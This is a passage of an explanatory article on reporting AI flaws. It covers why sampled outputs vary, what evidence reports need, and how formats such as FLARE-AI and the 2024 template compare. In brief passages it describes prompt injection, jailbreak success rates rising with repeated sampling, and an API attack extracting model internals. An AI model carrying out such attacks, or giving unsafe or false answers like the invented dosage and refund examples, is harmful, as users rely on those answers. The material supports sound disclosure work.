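# Reporting AI flaws: standard formats and the evidence needed when outputs vary

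## What an AI flaw report is, and why varying outputs make it hard to check

An AI flaw report is a structured account, with evidence, of an AI system behaving in a way it should not. The reporter may be a user, a security researcher or an academic. The report goes to someone who can act on it, whether the developer, a coordinating body that passes such reports on, or a public database. The practice comes from software security, where outsiders have reported faults to vendors through organised channels for about thirty years. It fits AI systems awkwardly, in large part because the same input does not always produce the same output.

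Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller a small child can take, and sends the identical question in ten fresh conversations. Nine answers are fine, but the tenth gives an adult dose. If the saved conversation is genuine, the parent can certainly report that the chatbot can give dangerous advice on this question. The parent can say only loosely that it does so one time in ten, because ten runs are few and the true rate could be well above or below that. The parent can't claim that the chatbot gets children's doses wrong in general, because the test covered one question about one drug. More repetitions also won't settle whether the tenth answer is a flaw or the kind of slip the developer already warns users about, because that depends on what the system should do.

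The developer also has trouble checking the report. If the harmful answer comes up one time in ten, an engineer who tries the question once has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. An engineer who tries it ten times still has about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power). So a failed attempt to reproduce the answer is weak evidence that the parent made a mistake.

### Flaws, vulnerabilities, incidents and hazards

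A flaw is behaviour by an AI system that violates the system's stated purpose or limits, or any explicit or implicit policy, including those on safety and security. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product. An incident is an event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.

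These definitions overlap. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source system for writing and sending flaw reports, defines hazard and vulnerability in the same words, noting only that safety engineers tend to use the first term and security professionals the second. It treats flaw as the broadest term, because a flaw requires neither a malicious actor nor any harm so far. The painkiller answer would be a flaw as soon as it appeared on the screen, and an incident if a parent followed it and a child fell ill.

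In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed the term "flaw" because many complaints about AI systems, especially reports of bias, do not meet the security definition of a vulnerability. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Intent means the model's stated purpose and intended uses, and scope means the limits of its intended operation, including known weaknesses. Whether behaviour counts as a flaw therefore depends on the developer's own documentation, typically a model card, which describes what a model is for and how well it performs. They compare Meta's Llama 2, which has an extensive card, with a base model that Mistral released with a sparse card for others to adapt and build into larger products. The same behaviour could be a reportable flaw in Llama 2 but not in Mistral's model.

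Longpre and colleagues instead define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy. Their wording closely follows half of the definition of a vulnerability in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the rulebook for the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. That definition refers to a security policy, which FLARE-AI widens to include safety and other undesirable effects.

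The choice between the two definitions matters most where documentation is thin. Under the 2024 definition, few problems count as flaws if the developer promises little. Cattell and colleagues recognized this and suggested that a use should come into scope once enough people adopt it, even if the developer didn't plan for it. The phrase "implicit policy" addresses the problem more directly, but it leads to arguments over what the policy was. It is obvious without any documentation that a chatbot should not recommend an adult dose for a toddler, but much less obvious whether it should refuse to praise a bad business plan.

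### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, usually shorter than a word. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the process as a loop in which the model predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and predicts again.

The prediction is a whole list of probabilities, and chance enters when the software picks from that list. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, sets out the steps. The network takes the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 to 100,000 of them. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. For a token *i* with score *z*,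 the probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and τ is the temperature, a positive number that the user or the operator of the product chooses.

Each token drawn is added to the text the network uses to compute the next set of probabilities, so an unlikely draw early in an answer can change the rest of it. The parent's tenth conversation may have gone differently without any malfunction, because the same network can run the same computation and a different token can be drawn.

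Temperature controls how much the output can vary. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that at a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's learned probabilities unmodified. Above 1, the distribution flattens and lower-ranked tokens come up more often. As the temperature approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the top-ranked token. In theory this makes the output repeatable, but deployed systems can vary even then.

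An invented example shows how much temperature can change a reported rate. Suppose the whole painkiller answer depends on one token, and at temperature 1 the safe token has a probability of 0.9 and the dangerous one 0.1. By the formula above, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the dangerous token's probability to about 0.012, or one run in 82, and a temperature of 2 raises it to 0.25, or one run in four. The model, prompt and learned scores are the same in all three cases. Real answers involve many draws, so the rate for a complete answer will not follow the formula this closely, but a reported rate of "one in ten" means little without the settings used.

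Operators may also exclude the least likely tokens. In top-k sampling, the software chooses from a fixed number of the most likely tokens; in nucleus sampling, it chooses from the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of the probability. *Reliability Under Randomness* explains that very unlikely tokens can degrade the text when the software occasionally picks them. For reporters, this means a rare harmful continuation may be possible in one product and impossible in another that runs the same model.

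### The model and the system around it

The parent was using a system, meaning the whole product, which includes the model (the trained network), the developer's instructions to it, any filters on inputs and outputs, and tools such as web search.

Whether an output counts as a flaw can depend on which system produced it and what that system's documentation promises. In an example from Cattell and colleagues, a language model can produce hate speech, a limitation documented in its model card. A company deploys the model with a hate-speech detector and states in the card for the complete system that the product blocks such text. Hate speech that reaches a customer is then a flaw in the product, even though it is a known limitation of the model alone.

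People also use the same model in many forms, as developers stressed to Longpre and colleagues. Their example is Claude, Anthropic's family of models, which comes in several versions and modes and is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. An output from one of these is weak evidence of how the others behave until someone tests them.

Most consumer models run on the developer's own servers. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of these models cannot easily see which version they have, and that nobody can reproduce a problem once the developer has fixed it. A recipient who gets ten answers without the flaw cannot tell from those answers alone whether they were lucky with the sampling, are testing a different configuration, or are using a system that has changed since the parent used it.

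### What the software catalogue takes for granted

Software security has a shared format for describing faults, and it is the obvious thing to copy. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, or CVE, gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier and a record. Cattell and colleagues describe three components of a full entry:

- Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a standard scheme for naming products, which lets an organisation check quickly whether it runs the affected one.
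- Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of weakness. The type numbered CWE-319, for example, covers sending sensitive information unencrypted.
- The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which, in the description on NIST's *National Vulnerability Database*, captures a vulnerability's main characteristics and produces a number for its severity.

Not every entry carries all three. The CVE Program requires at least one product, a type or cause, a prose description and a public reference, but not a severity score. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, long tried to add scores and product lists to every entry in its database. It stopped in April 2026, after submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and now routinely adds these details only to the entries it ranks as priorities (NIST, 2026).

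The minimum content also doesn't include how often the fault occurs. For most software, this omission matters little. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program copies a long input into a space reserved for a short one and overwrites the neighbouring memory. Anyone who sends that input to the same version of the program, set up the same way, can normally expect the same fault. A stranger can then check the claim with little more than the product, version and weakness type. Some software faults depend on timing and appear only occasionally, but even then an investigator can often find the faulty code. The painkiller answer can't be traced to a faulty line of code. As Cattell and colleagues put it, machine-learning models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states.

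The CVE catalogue's rules forbid the organisations that assign identifiers from basing that decision on the type of technology alone, and the rules specifically mention artificial intelligence. The decision depends on how closely the problem resembles an ordinary vulnerability. Cattell and colleagues counted two machine-learning entries in 2024. One involved a language model but was a familiar kind of security failure, because it let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. They found the other, a way to build a copy of an email-security company's model, harder to assess. When the security firm Skylight Cyber found a vulnerability in Cylance's malware detector, the coordination centre CERT published a note on it, but the vulnerability received no CVE identifier.

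### Expected errors, and errors that are not

The missing occurrence rate stems from a difference in what people expect. Cattell and colleagues argue that users and vendors expect machine-learning systems to make mistakes, so a single mistake is rarely notable. People should usually assess mistakes together, in a representative sample of the system's work, before calling them an issue.

Their example is a spam filter, which every user knows will let some junk through. A report that it misclassified one email is of little use and may lead at most to a small addition to the training data. Even thousands of missed emails may change little if the filter handled many millions. For example, 5,000 misses among 50 million spam messages is one in 10,000. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter, because the vendor may then have to change more than the training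 data.

Under the CVE Program's rules, a way to bypass an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. The program could therefore reject a report describing a method for evading a spam filter, although Cattell and colleagues consider such a report worth having. This is a fair argument for a separate kind of report.

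For the same reason, any report on a varying system has to distinguish one-off errors from systematic ones. Cattell and colleagues define one-off errors as normal errors within the model's expected error rate, and systematic errors as those that come from biases in the training data and lead to harmful outputs. One of their examples of a systematic error is a Google image classifier that mislabelled pictures. In their proposed template, the reporter states which kind of error the report concerns. But they define systematic errors by their cause, and outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. Outsiders can observe whether a failure recurs, so in practice a systematic flaw is a failure that recurs across a defined set of inputs more often than the system's documentation or known error rate allows.

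Sometimes the documentation specifies an acceptable error rate. The 2024 paper includes a sample statement of intent for a malware detector, which sets a false negative rate of 0.1 on the data of each customer above a certain size. Missing ten of every hundred malicious files would be within that limit, but missing thirty of every hundred over a long period would not. Makers of general-purpose chatbots rarely publish a comparable figure for something like advice on children's medicines, so the reporter and recipient are left to argue about what rate anyone should have expected.

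Weighing errors collectively also allows both reporters and vendors to mislead. A reporter can run a prompt 500 times and send in the five worst answers. A vendor can dismiss a sound report by claiming that the system is performing within its normal range, based on figures that no outsider can check. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge both dangers and propose an independent panel to hear disputes.

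They also make an exception that matters for the parent who got one bad answer in ten. Some outputs are so unacceptable to the developer that a single occurrence is an issue, whatever the error rate. They call these "not-even-once" incidents and place them at one end of a spectrum. At the other end are small errors that become a problem only in enormous numbers. They concede that placing an output on this spectrum is a case-by-case judgement. Sexual material involving children is one of the clearest not-even-once cases. Longpre and colleagues warn that even possessing the evidence may be illegal, so a reporter must not rerun the prompt to measure a rate. A dangerous dose for a toddler plausibly qualifies too, but on the 2024 account the developer decides what is unacceptable, and the parent may have no way of knowing the developer's view before sending the report.

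## What the proposed report formats ask for

The parent who got one dangerous painkiller answer in ten conversations has to report it on a form before the developer can respond, and the developer may never learn what the form leaves out. Since 2024, researchers have proposed three formats: a template by Cattell and colleagues (2024), a flaw report card (2025), and FLARE-AI, which went online as a demonstration in July 2026. Developers, security agencies and public databases also have their own forms. The 2024 template and FLARE-AI both have an obvious place to record the dangerous answer, but not the nine answers that weren't dangerous.

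### The 2024 template

Cattell and colleagues designed their template for a user to fill in and send to the vendor. It has four parts:

- General information: the vendor, the system and the reporter.
- Description of the flaw: the kind of report, and whether it concerns a one-off or a systematic error.
- Information about the model: how the behaviour contradicts the intent and scope in the model card.
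- Sample set: a table with inputs in one column and outputs in the other, or a structured data file if the set is large.

The general information is easy to supply. There is no separate line for the version or settings, though a careful reporter could add them to the system details.

The description is harder to fill in. The paper sorts reports into three kinds. Infrastructure reports concern the software around a model, such as the machine-learning library PyTorch. Model design failure reports concern inputs manipulated to change the output, such as a malicious file that an attacker alters until a malware detector lets it through. Error reports concern the model's normal mistakes and those that better training data could correct. The painkiller answer is an error, but the template mentions only infrastructure and design failures as kinds of report. It then requires a choice between one-off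 and systematic, which is a distinction between errors, so the omission looks like an oversight. The parent has a bigger difficulty, because ten runs of one question are a poor basis for choosing either label.

The right category can also depend on the product. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Cattell and colleagues class this as either a design failure or an error, depending on the context, because it may have little effect on a basic chatbot but a large effect on one that can access the user's email or calendar.

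The part about the model card is the template's best feature because it requires the reporter to explain what should have happened. It can also prevent pointless reports. For example, one of the paper's sample scope statements excludes prompt injections for a language model with no protections, so readers know not to report them.

The sample set causes the most trouble when a system's outputs vary. A submission needs only one sample, and the outputs should be ones the model ought not to generate, which leaves out the nine acceptable answers. A parent who sends only the tenth conversation has filled in the template correctly, but the vendor can't tell from it whether the dangerous dose came up once in ten runs or once in a thousand.

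The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim and then compares the claim with the model card. If the data are incomplete or flawed, the vendor can ask for more or reject the report on statistical grounds. A report may therefore be rejected for lacking figures that the template had no place for. Cattell and colleagues also wanted software to rerun the samples automatically. This would save reporters some work, but a single rerun would usually miss the painkiller flaw.

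The design suits classifiers better than chatbots. Several of the paper's examples are spam filters and malware detectors, which normally give the same verdict on the same file, so one row of the table is enough to reproduce a failure and many rows show how widespread it is. For a chatbot, the two-column table can record the variation between runs, but only if the reporter enters the question again for every run and includes the good answers.

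Outsiders can supply statistics if they have the right information and tools. Organisers tested the framework at Generative Red Team 2, an event at the hacker conference DEF CON 32. According to Longpre and colleagues, participants received detailed model cards and used a dedicated platform to prepare statistically valid reports. A parent at home doesn't have such a platform, or perhaps a detailed model card.

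### The flaw report card of 2025

The next format came out of a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, participants called for standardised flaw reports, AI disclosure programmes and better ways to share information about flaws. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and a dozen other institutions then published a proposal that included a standard report template.

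Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the resulting card as a set of elements common in software-security disclosure, meant to make flaws easier to reproduce and triage. Triage is the recipient's first sorting of reports by validity, urgency and responsible team. Under the rules of conduct that came with the card, reporters should do no harm to users, protect privacy and report responsibly.

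Besides a report form, the proposal called for companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith. It also called for a Disclosure Coordination Center, a public clearinghouse for known flaws and developers' efforts to fix them, because systems with similar training data or designs often share flaws.

AI flaw reports can sensibly borrow fields from software security for the product, the steps to reproduce a fault and the reporter's contact details. Software reports are less likely to include a field for the success rate, the share of trials in which the behaviour occurs, because they seldom need one. The researchers planned a website for submitting standardised reports, and several of them later built FLARE-AI.

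### Twelve existing schemes compared

Before designing their own form, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 prominent reporting systems between July 2025 and January 2026. They counted the fields in each form and checked which of 29 categories of information it explicitly requested, such as the reporter's identity and the affected industry. The table gives their figures for eight of the systems and for FLARE-AI. A range means that some fields appear only after certain answers.

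| Form or scheme | Purpose | Required fields | Total fields | Categories covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through the bounty platform Bugcrowd | Security faults in OpenAI's products | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Anthropic, through the bounty platform HackerOne | Security faults in Anthropic's products | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Public catalogue of AI failures | 6 | 13–19 | 11 |
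| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Public archive of incidents in the news | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| OECD common reporting framework | Shared scheme for countries and institutions | 7 | 29 | 21 |
| CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) | Coordinating disclosure with vendors | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Cyber incidents, especially in government and critical infrastructure | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
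| MITRE ATLAS | Attacks on AI systems | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| FLARE-AI | Any flaw in a general-purpose AI system | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

The number of fields is a poor guide to how much a form collects. OpenAI's form covers 11 categories with seven fields, while the AI Incident Database covers nine with 19. The OECD framework covers more categories than MITRE ATLAS with just over half as many fields. FLARE-AI covers the most categories, 22, but this is less impressive than it looks because its designers also wrote the list of categories.

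Three of the 12 schemes allow anonymous reports, nine have a way to publish them, and eight share or coordinate reports with other organisations. Only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on child sexual abuse material. Most schemes collect only the model's name, or leave details such as the version to a free-text box.

People can also be confused about where to report a flaw. OpenAI has one form for security vulnerabilities and another for content that breaks its policies or falls short of expectations, so the parent would need to know that a wrong dose belongs on the second form. Google defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme, and sends complaints about content elsewhere. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes.

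When several systems share a flaw, a responsible researcher might want to notify a dozen organisations, and filling in all their forms could take a day or more (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

### How FLARE-AI builds a report

FLARE-AI's designers showed early versions to 49 experts at 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The largest groups were 14 academic researchers and nine people from AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Others came from incident databases, bug bounty platforms and bodies that coordinate vulnerability disclosure. Security researchers tried the form by reporting real flaws they had found earlier.

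Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their consultation drew mainly on North America and Europe. Their list of participants also has no group of ordinary users, although they intended the form for everyday users as well as experts. The consultation is therefore fairly good evidence of what security researchers and report recipients want, but weaker evidence of whether an everyday user, such as a worried parent, would finish the form.

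The form has eight steps and opens with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm, for example to people, rights or property?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, whether real or synthetic?

If the reporter answers yes to the question about abuse material, the form stops the normal submission and directs them to the appropriate authorities. It uses the other two answers to classify the report as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. The parent would presumably answer no to all three questions, since the child came to no harm and there is no obvious way for an attacker to exploit the AI's answer. The form would then classify the report as a hazard and leave out questions about attackers.

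The paper lists six core fields that every report must contain:

- an identifier for the reporter
- the system
- the classification of the flaw
- a description
- the categories of impact
- a timestamp

The identifier presumably need not be a name, because the designers made contact details optional after hearing that compulsory ones would discourage anonymous reports.

Reporters with more information can fill in a longer form of up to 30 fields. The optional ones include steps to reproduce the flaw, evidence files with a description of each, the people affected, the location, any policy the behaviour may violate, and whether the flaw is already public. Another field records a session identifier, which lets the developer look up the conversation in its own logs. This is especially useful when outputs vary, because an engineer who finds the parent's tenth conversation doesn't have to wait for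 the same answer to come up again.

Some features make the longer path easier. Once the reporter selects a system, the form links to its policies, whereas with the 2024 template the reporter has to find the relevant documentation. Menus list standard categories of harm, with more specific ones appearing after the reporter picks a broad one, and free-text boxes are available for anything the menus don't cover. Reporters who don't know which model they used can select "unknown" instead of guessing.

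The experts' comments changed several questions. The phrase "real-world" incident confused people, so the designers replaced it with a plainer question about whether harm has already occurred. Academic researchers argued that a fault such as excessive flattery might look trivial in one conversation but become serious across millions, so the designers split severity into separate ratings for individuals and for society. They also changed "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original label seemed to imply that the reporter had done something wrong.

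### A report that software can read

FLARE-AI produces its reports in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information so that software can find it. One line of the example report pairs the label "severity" with the value "high". A database can use this label to list all the high-severity reports without anyone reading the prose.

Reporters can also download a version in JSON-LD (linked data). It adds standard definitions and links so that software can recognise the "system" in a report as a particular application with its own developer and documentation. General items such as the author and description use the public Schema.org vocabulary, while items specific to AI use FLARE-AI's own. The file also contains a full copy of the plain JSON report for recipients whose software can't process the links.

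Shared labels allow conversion between formats. According to Longpre and colleagues, FLARE-AI's reports convert to and from the formats that several established schemes use:

- For the CVE catalogue, the report supplies the type of vulnerability, how an attack works and what it affects. Its account of the causes maps onto the CWE types.
- For AVID, it supplies the affected model, the category of harm, and measures of severity, prevalence and reproducibility.
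- For CERT/CC, it adds the parties affected and the timetable for disclosure.
- For CISA, it uses a format that shows the status of a vulnerability, for example whether someone is already exploiting it or has fixed it.

Converting a report to another format can lose information. An incident report typically describes both a flaw and the harm it did, but a vulnerability report may cover only the flaw, and some recipients want only a few of the fields. A success rate is particularly easy to lose. In a CVE record, the parent's figure of one bad answer in ten runs would probably have to go in the prose description.

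### Where the report goes

The designers' broader aim was to replace a dozen submissions with one. When a reporter names a model, FLARE-AI identifies the developer, coordinators and databases that should receive the report, and the reporter chooses which to include. Reporters do not have to share anything, because the system does not store reports centrally and they can download the file instead of sending it.

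The paper describes a service that lets reporters choose from dozens of recipients and delivers reports through a direct software connection or official email addresses. Zhu and colleagues called the version launched on 1 July 2026 a demo and said it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. For the rest, it produced a list of suggested recipients and a report to download. Reporters therefore need to check which organisations on the list will receive the report, and send it to the others themselves.

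One of the connections is to VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate responses to software vulnerabilities. Experts still decide what happens to a report that arrives this way. According to Carnegie Mellon University, which hosts CERT/CC, they review the report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and vendors. They can also issue a CVE identifier.

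Longpre and colleagues call FLARE-AI a coordination tool. They do not format its reports for regulators such as the EU AI Office, and filing one does not fulfil a legal duty to report. Reporting standards are still changing, and ISO, the international standards body, is developing one for AI incidents. A US bill would have NIST write standards for reporting flaws and keep a central database, according to *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas*, from the Argentine news site El Destape.

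### The missing count

The proposed formats do not guarantee that a report will show how often a flaw occurs. A reporter can complete all six of FLARE-AI's core fields without giving the number of trials or a success rate. The optional fields include "statistical validation metrics", but the paper does not explain which metrics these are or what to enter.

None of the survey's 29 categories is a number of trials either. The nearest is the extent to which an issue is "widespread or frequently occurring", which combines how many people are exposed to a flaw with how often it appears per trial. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous dose one time in ten on a question that 1,000 people ask, and one time in 10,000 on another question that a million people ask. Each question produces about 100 dangerous answers, so both could get the same label for prevalence. But an engineer who runs each question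 ten times has about a 65% chance of seeing the flaw on the first and a 0.1% chance on the second.

Another category covers instructions for "reliably replicating" the issue. The parent's instructions could be perfect and still fail to reproduce the issue nine times out of ten, so a recipient who reads "reliably" literally could reject a real flaw.

Longpre and colleagues include a complete example report about an attack that extracted part of the internal workings of OpenAI's models through their programming interface. The report rates the severity as "high" and the prevalence as "uncommon". It describes the steps to reproduce the attack in prose, but doesn't give a number of trials or a success rate. Those figures matter less here than for the painkiller answer, because the attack recovers numbers from inside a model and the report shows how accurate they were, with a mean squared error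 of 10⁻⁴.

But nothing in the example supports the word "uncommon", which might mean that the attack rarely works, that few people could carry it out, or that few systems are open to it. The example also combines ChatGPT, OpenAI's programming interface and its testing page under one name, although developers had told the designers they needed to know which one a reporter had used. It names GPT-3.5-Turbo as the model, but the detailed results in its description come from two others, ada and babbage. An engineer could therefore be unsure what to test, even though the report satisfies the machine-readable format.

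Moving to another scheme may not solve the problem. The OECD framework covers 21 of the survey's categories and AVID covers 11, but none of those categories is the number of trials, so the OECD framework's wider coverage doesn't show that it collects that number. FLARE-AI's conversion does carry a measure of reproducibility into AVID's scoring, so some information about repetition should survive there. The OECD framework is for reporting incidents, and some countries, including the Netherlands, already use it to share information internally. An incident that has hurt someone is worth recording even if nobody can estimate how often it would recur, but the rate becomes important when a developer has to decide whether a fix worked.

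For now, reporters can put the numbers in the description. The parent could write, "I asked this question in ten new conversations; one answer gave an adult dose," and attach all ten conversations as evidence, with a note identifying the bad one. This works on almost any form with a free-text box, though software can't sort or compare reports by a number in a paragraph.

### Short forms and long ones

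The security researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted feared that too many required fields on a form would lead to fewer reports. Academic researchers pointed out that a reporter usually can't know whether a fault came from the training data, user feedback or the developer's hidden instructions, particularly when the system is closed. Reporters who are required to answer such questions will probably guess.

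An engineer who receives a report needs the model, version and access route to find the right system, and the location can matter because laws differ. Large developers have separate teams for security, privacy, safety and user support, and structured answers help send a report to the right one. Recipients also consider it critical to know whether a flaw is already public, because that affects how fast they must act. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms, among those surveyed, include this question.

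Sparse reports also take up recipients' time. El Destape notes specialists' concern that FLARE-AI will have to filter out irrelevant submissions. Security researchers raised the related problem of near-duplicates, which describe the same flaw with slightly different prompts or outputs, and suggested that software match reports by meaning instead of exact wording. Varying outputs make such duplicates inevitable, because two parents who run into the same flaw will rarely get the same text. Their reports could be useful together, but only if each includes the number of attempts, because ten reports of one bad answer each could come from ten conversations or from ten thousand.

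As a compromise, FLARE-AI has a short required section and a longer optional one. This is a sensible design, and probably better for a mixed public than CISA's minimum of 18 required fields, but nobody has yet shown that it works. Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on the number of reports, and on how quickly recipients can triage them, for future research. It is plausible that long forms put people off, but the consultation only recorded that experts expected this and did not compare completion rates.

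Optional fields can also put members of the public at a disadvantage. A professional tester will probably fill in the statistics, because a well-supported report has a better chance of success, but a member of the public will probably skip them. The recipient then can't tell from a blank whether the person tried once, tried fifty times and forgot to mention it, or didn't understand the question.

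There is little reason to make such a compromise for the success rate, because reporters can easily give the raw numbers behind it. The form needs only two boxes, for how many times the reporter tried and how many times the problem appeared. Someone who saw the flaw once and stopped can enter 1 and 1, and the recipient will know that there is no useful estimate of the rate. Temperature and the exact model version are much harder for a consumer to record, so an "unknown" option makes sense for those. FLARE-AI already hides irrelevant questions, so it could show the two boxes only when repetition is safe and legal.

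Another approach makes the companies that run the systems responsible for reporting. In August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 members including Nvidia and Cisco, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes it as a way for organisations to learn from AI security incidents in confidence. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), participants would have to disclose certain mishaps involving AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks, and keep detailed records of them. A company can automatically log what its agents do, so keeping a long record takes it much less work than it would take an outside reporter. But the proposal covers security incidents at participating companies, and would do little for a parent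 who sees a wrong dose on the screen.

### The fields side by side

The table compares the fields of the 2024 template with those Longpre and colleagues describe for FLARE-AI. The last column marks the information needed when the same input can give different outputs.

| Information | 2024 template | FLARE-AI | Needed because outputs vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Included | Core | No |
| Developer and system | Included | Core | No |
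| Version | Not listed | Included in the example report | No, software reports need it too |
| Settings, such as temperature | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Date and time | Not listed | Core | No |
| Description of the behaviour | Included | Core | No |
| Documentation or policy violated | Included | Optional | No |
| Input and offending output | Included, and one pair is enough | Optional, as steps and evidence files | No |
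| Acceptable outputs from the same test | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Number of trials, and number showing the behaviour | Not listed | Not listed by name; "statistical validation metrics" are optional | Yes |
| One-off or systematic error | Included | Not listed; the example report has a prevalence label | Yes |
| Rule for deciding which outputs count | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Session identifier | Not listed | Optional | Yes, to find a run that is hard to repeat |
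| Impact | Not listed | Core | No |
| Whether the flaw is already public | Not listed | Optional | No |

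## Stating the flaw and recording the system it was found in

Whichever form a reporter uses, the description has to make clear what the system did wrong and which system did it. In an invented example, an airline's published policy allows refunds only within 24 hours of booking, and the chat assistant on its website usually gets this right. One day a customer who booked three days earlier asks for her money back, and the assistant promises her a full refund. The airline then refuses to pay.

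Her complaint is fair, but "the assistant promises refunds it shouldn't" could mean several things, and one saved conversation doesn't support all of them.

### Four claims that need different evidence

| Claim | In the invented airline example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: the behaviour can occur | The assistant promised a refund to someone who had booked three days earlier | One complete, genuine conversation |
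| Rate: it occurs at a given rate on defined inputs | It makes such promises in a stated share of conversations about late refunds | A defined set of questions, the number of trials and the number of false promises |
| Excess: it occurs more often than the documentation or a comparison system allows | It makes them more often than the airline's stated error limit, or than an earlier version did | A measured rate, plus the stated limit or the other system's rate on the same questions |
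| Attack: someone can bring it about reliably | A customer who follows a set procedure can nearly always get a promise | The procedure, the success rate per attempt and the number of attempts allowed |

All four also need a record of the system, described below.

A proof of concept is a single demonstration that supports a possibility claim. Later correct answers can't refute it. It may be enough for a "not-even-once" output, but it gives little idea of how urgent an ordinary mistake is.

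A claim about how often a flaw occurs means little without the inputs used to measure it. If the customer writes twenty questions designed to confuse the assistant, the rate she measures may be far higher than the rate among the airline's other customers. Asking each question only once is also unreliable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which examined how consistently models refuse harmful requests, estimated that a single test per prompt misclassifies 7.6% of prompts.

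An excess claim needs a baseline. The invented airline publishes no acceptable error rate for refund answers, so the customer would have to compare the website's assistant with another system, such as an earlier version or the assistant in the airline's app. The comparison is fair only if both systems get the same questions and the reporter scores their answers by the same rule.

An attack's reliability depends on how many tries the attacker gets. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety restrictions. The measured success rate rose as the researchers sampled more outputs per prompt, though each extra output added less than the one before. They argue that an interaction can count as unsafe if any sampled output is harmful.

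This is a reasonable way to count when the attacker can retry freely and can recognise success. If a behaviour occurs in 5% of independent trials, an attacker has about a 64% chance of seeing it at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰) and about a 95% chance in 60. A dishonest customer can keep opening new chats to get a written promise to show the airline, which makes the flaw a serious risk. The risk is much smaller when someone hides instructions in an email that an assistant will read only once, because the chance of success is then 5%. A report therefore has to give the number of attempts beside the success rate.

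A reliable attack is also little evidence of how often a flaw appears in ordinary use, because attackers write prompts that other customers wouldn't. Even a mistake that many honest customers run into may be hard to produce on demand.

Reporters don't have to make all four claims. An airline customer with one saved conversation can make the possibility claim immediately, and the airline can decide whether to measure the rate.

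### Naming the expected behaviour and its source

McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) judged flaw reports at the DEF CON 32 event. In *To Err is AI*, they point out that nobody can show a violation of a system's intent if the developer hasn't stated that intent. A report should therefore say what the system ought to have done and where that expectation comes from. Academic researchers similarly suggested that Longpre and colleagues add a field for the desired behaviour next to the one for the observed behaviour.

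The airline example involves two expectations. The first comes from the published policy, which tells customers when they can get a refund but doesn't mention the assistant. The second, that the assistant should describe the policy correctly, may not appear in any document. It is an implicit policy, though the airline would have a hard time disputing it.

Suppose the chat window also shows a notice that the assistant can make mistakes. The promise is still wrong, so the possibility claim still holds. The notice weakens an excess claim, because the airline has told customers to expect some errors, though not how many.

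The reporter should copy the relevant sentence of the policy, with the page's address and the date, and preferably save the whole page. Without this record, an engineer who reads the policy after the airline has changed it might conclude that the assistant was right.

When several documents apply, the best source is usually the one for the product the reporter used. The company that trained the underlying model probably has no position on this airline's refunds. Documents can also conflict. At DEF CON, the model card seemed to permit legal advice, but another document that participants weren't shown ruled it out. If the reporter can't find a source, she can write "no published source found" and explain why she expected different behavior, so that the recipient knows her reasoning even if they disagree with it.

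### A vague claim and a testable one

The airline customer's first draft might be:

> Your chatbot lies about refunds.

An engineer who reads this can't tell whether the user was on the website or the app, or whether the assistant got the deadline wrong, quoted the wrong amount or refused a refund that was due. The word "lies" also alleges an intent to deceive, which no test of the outputs can confirm or rule out.

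A testable version is longer:

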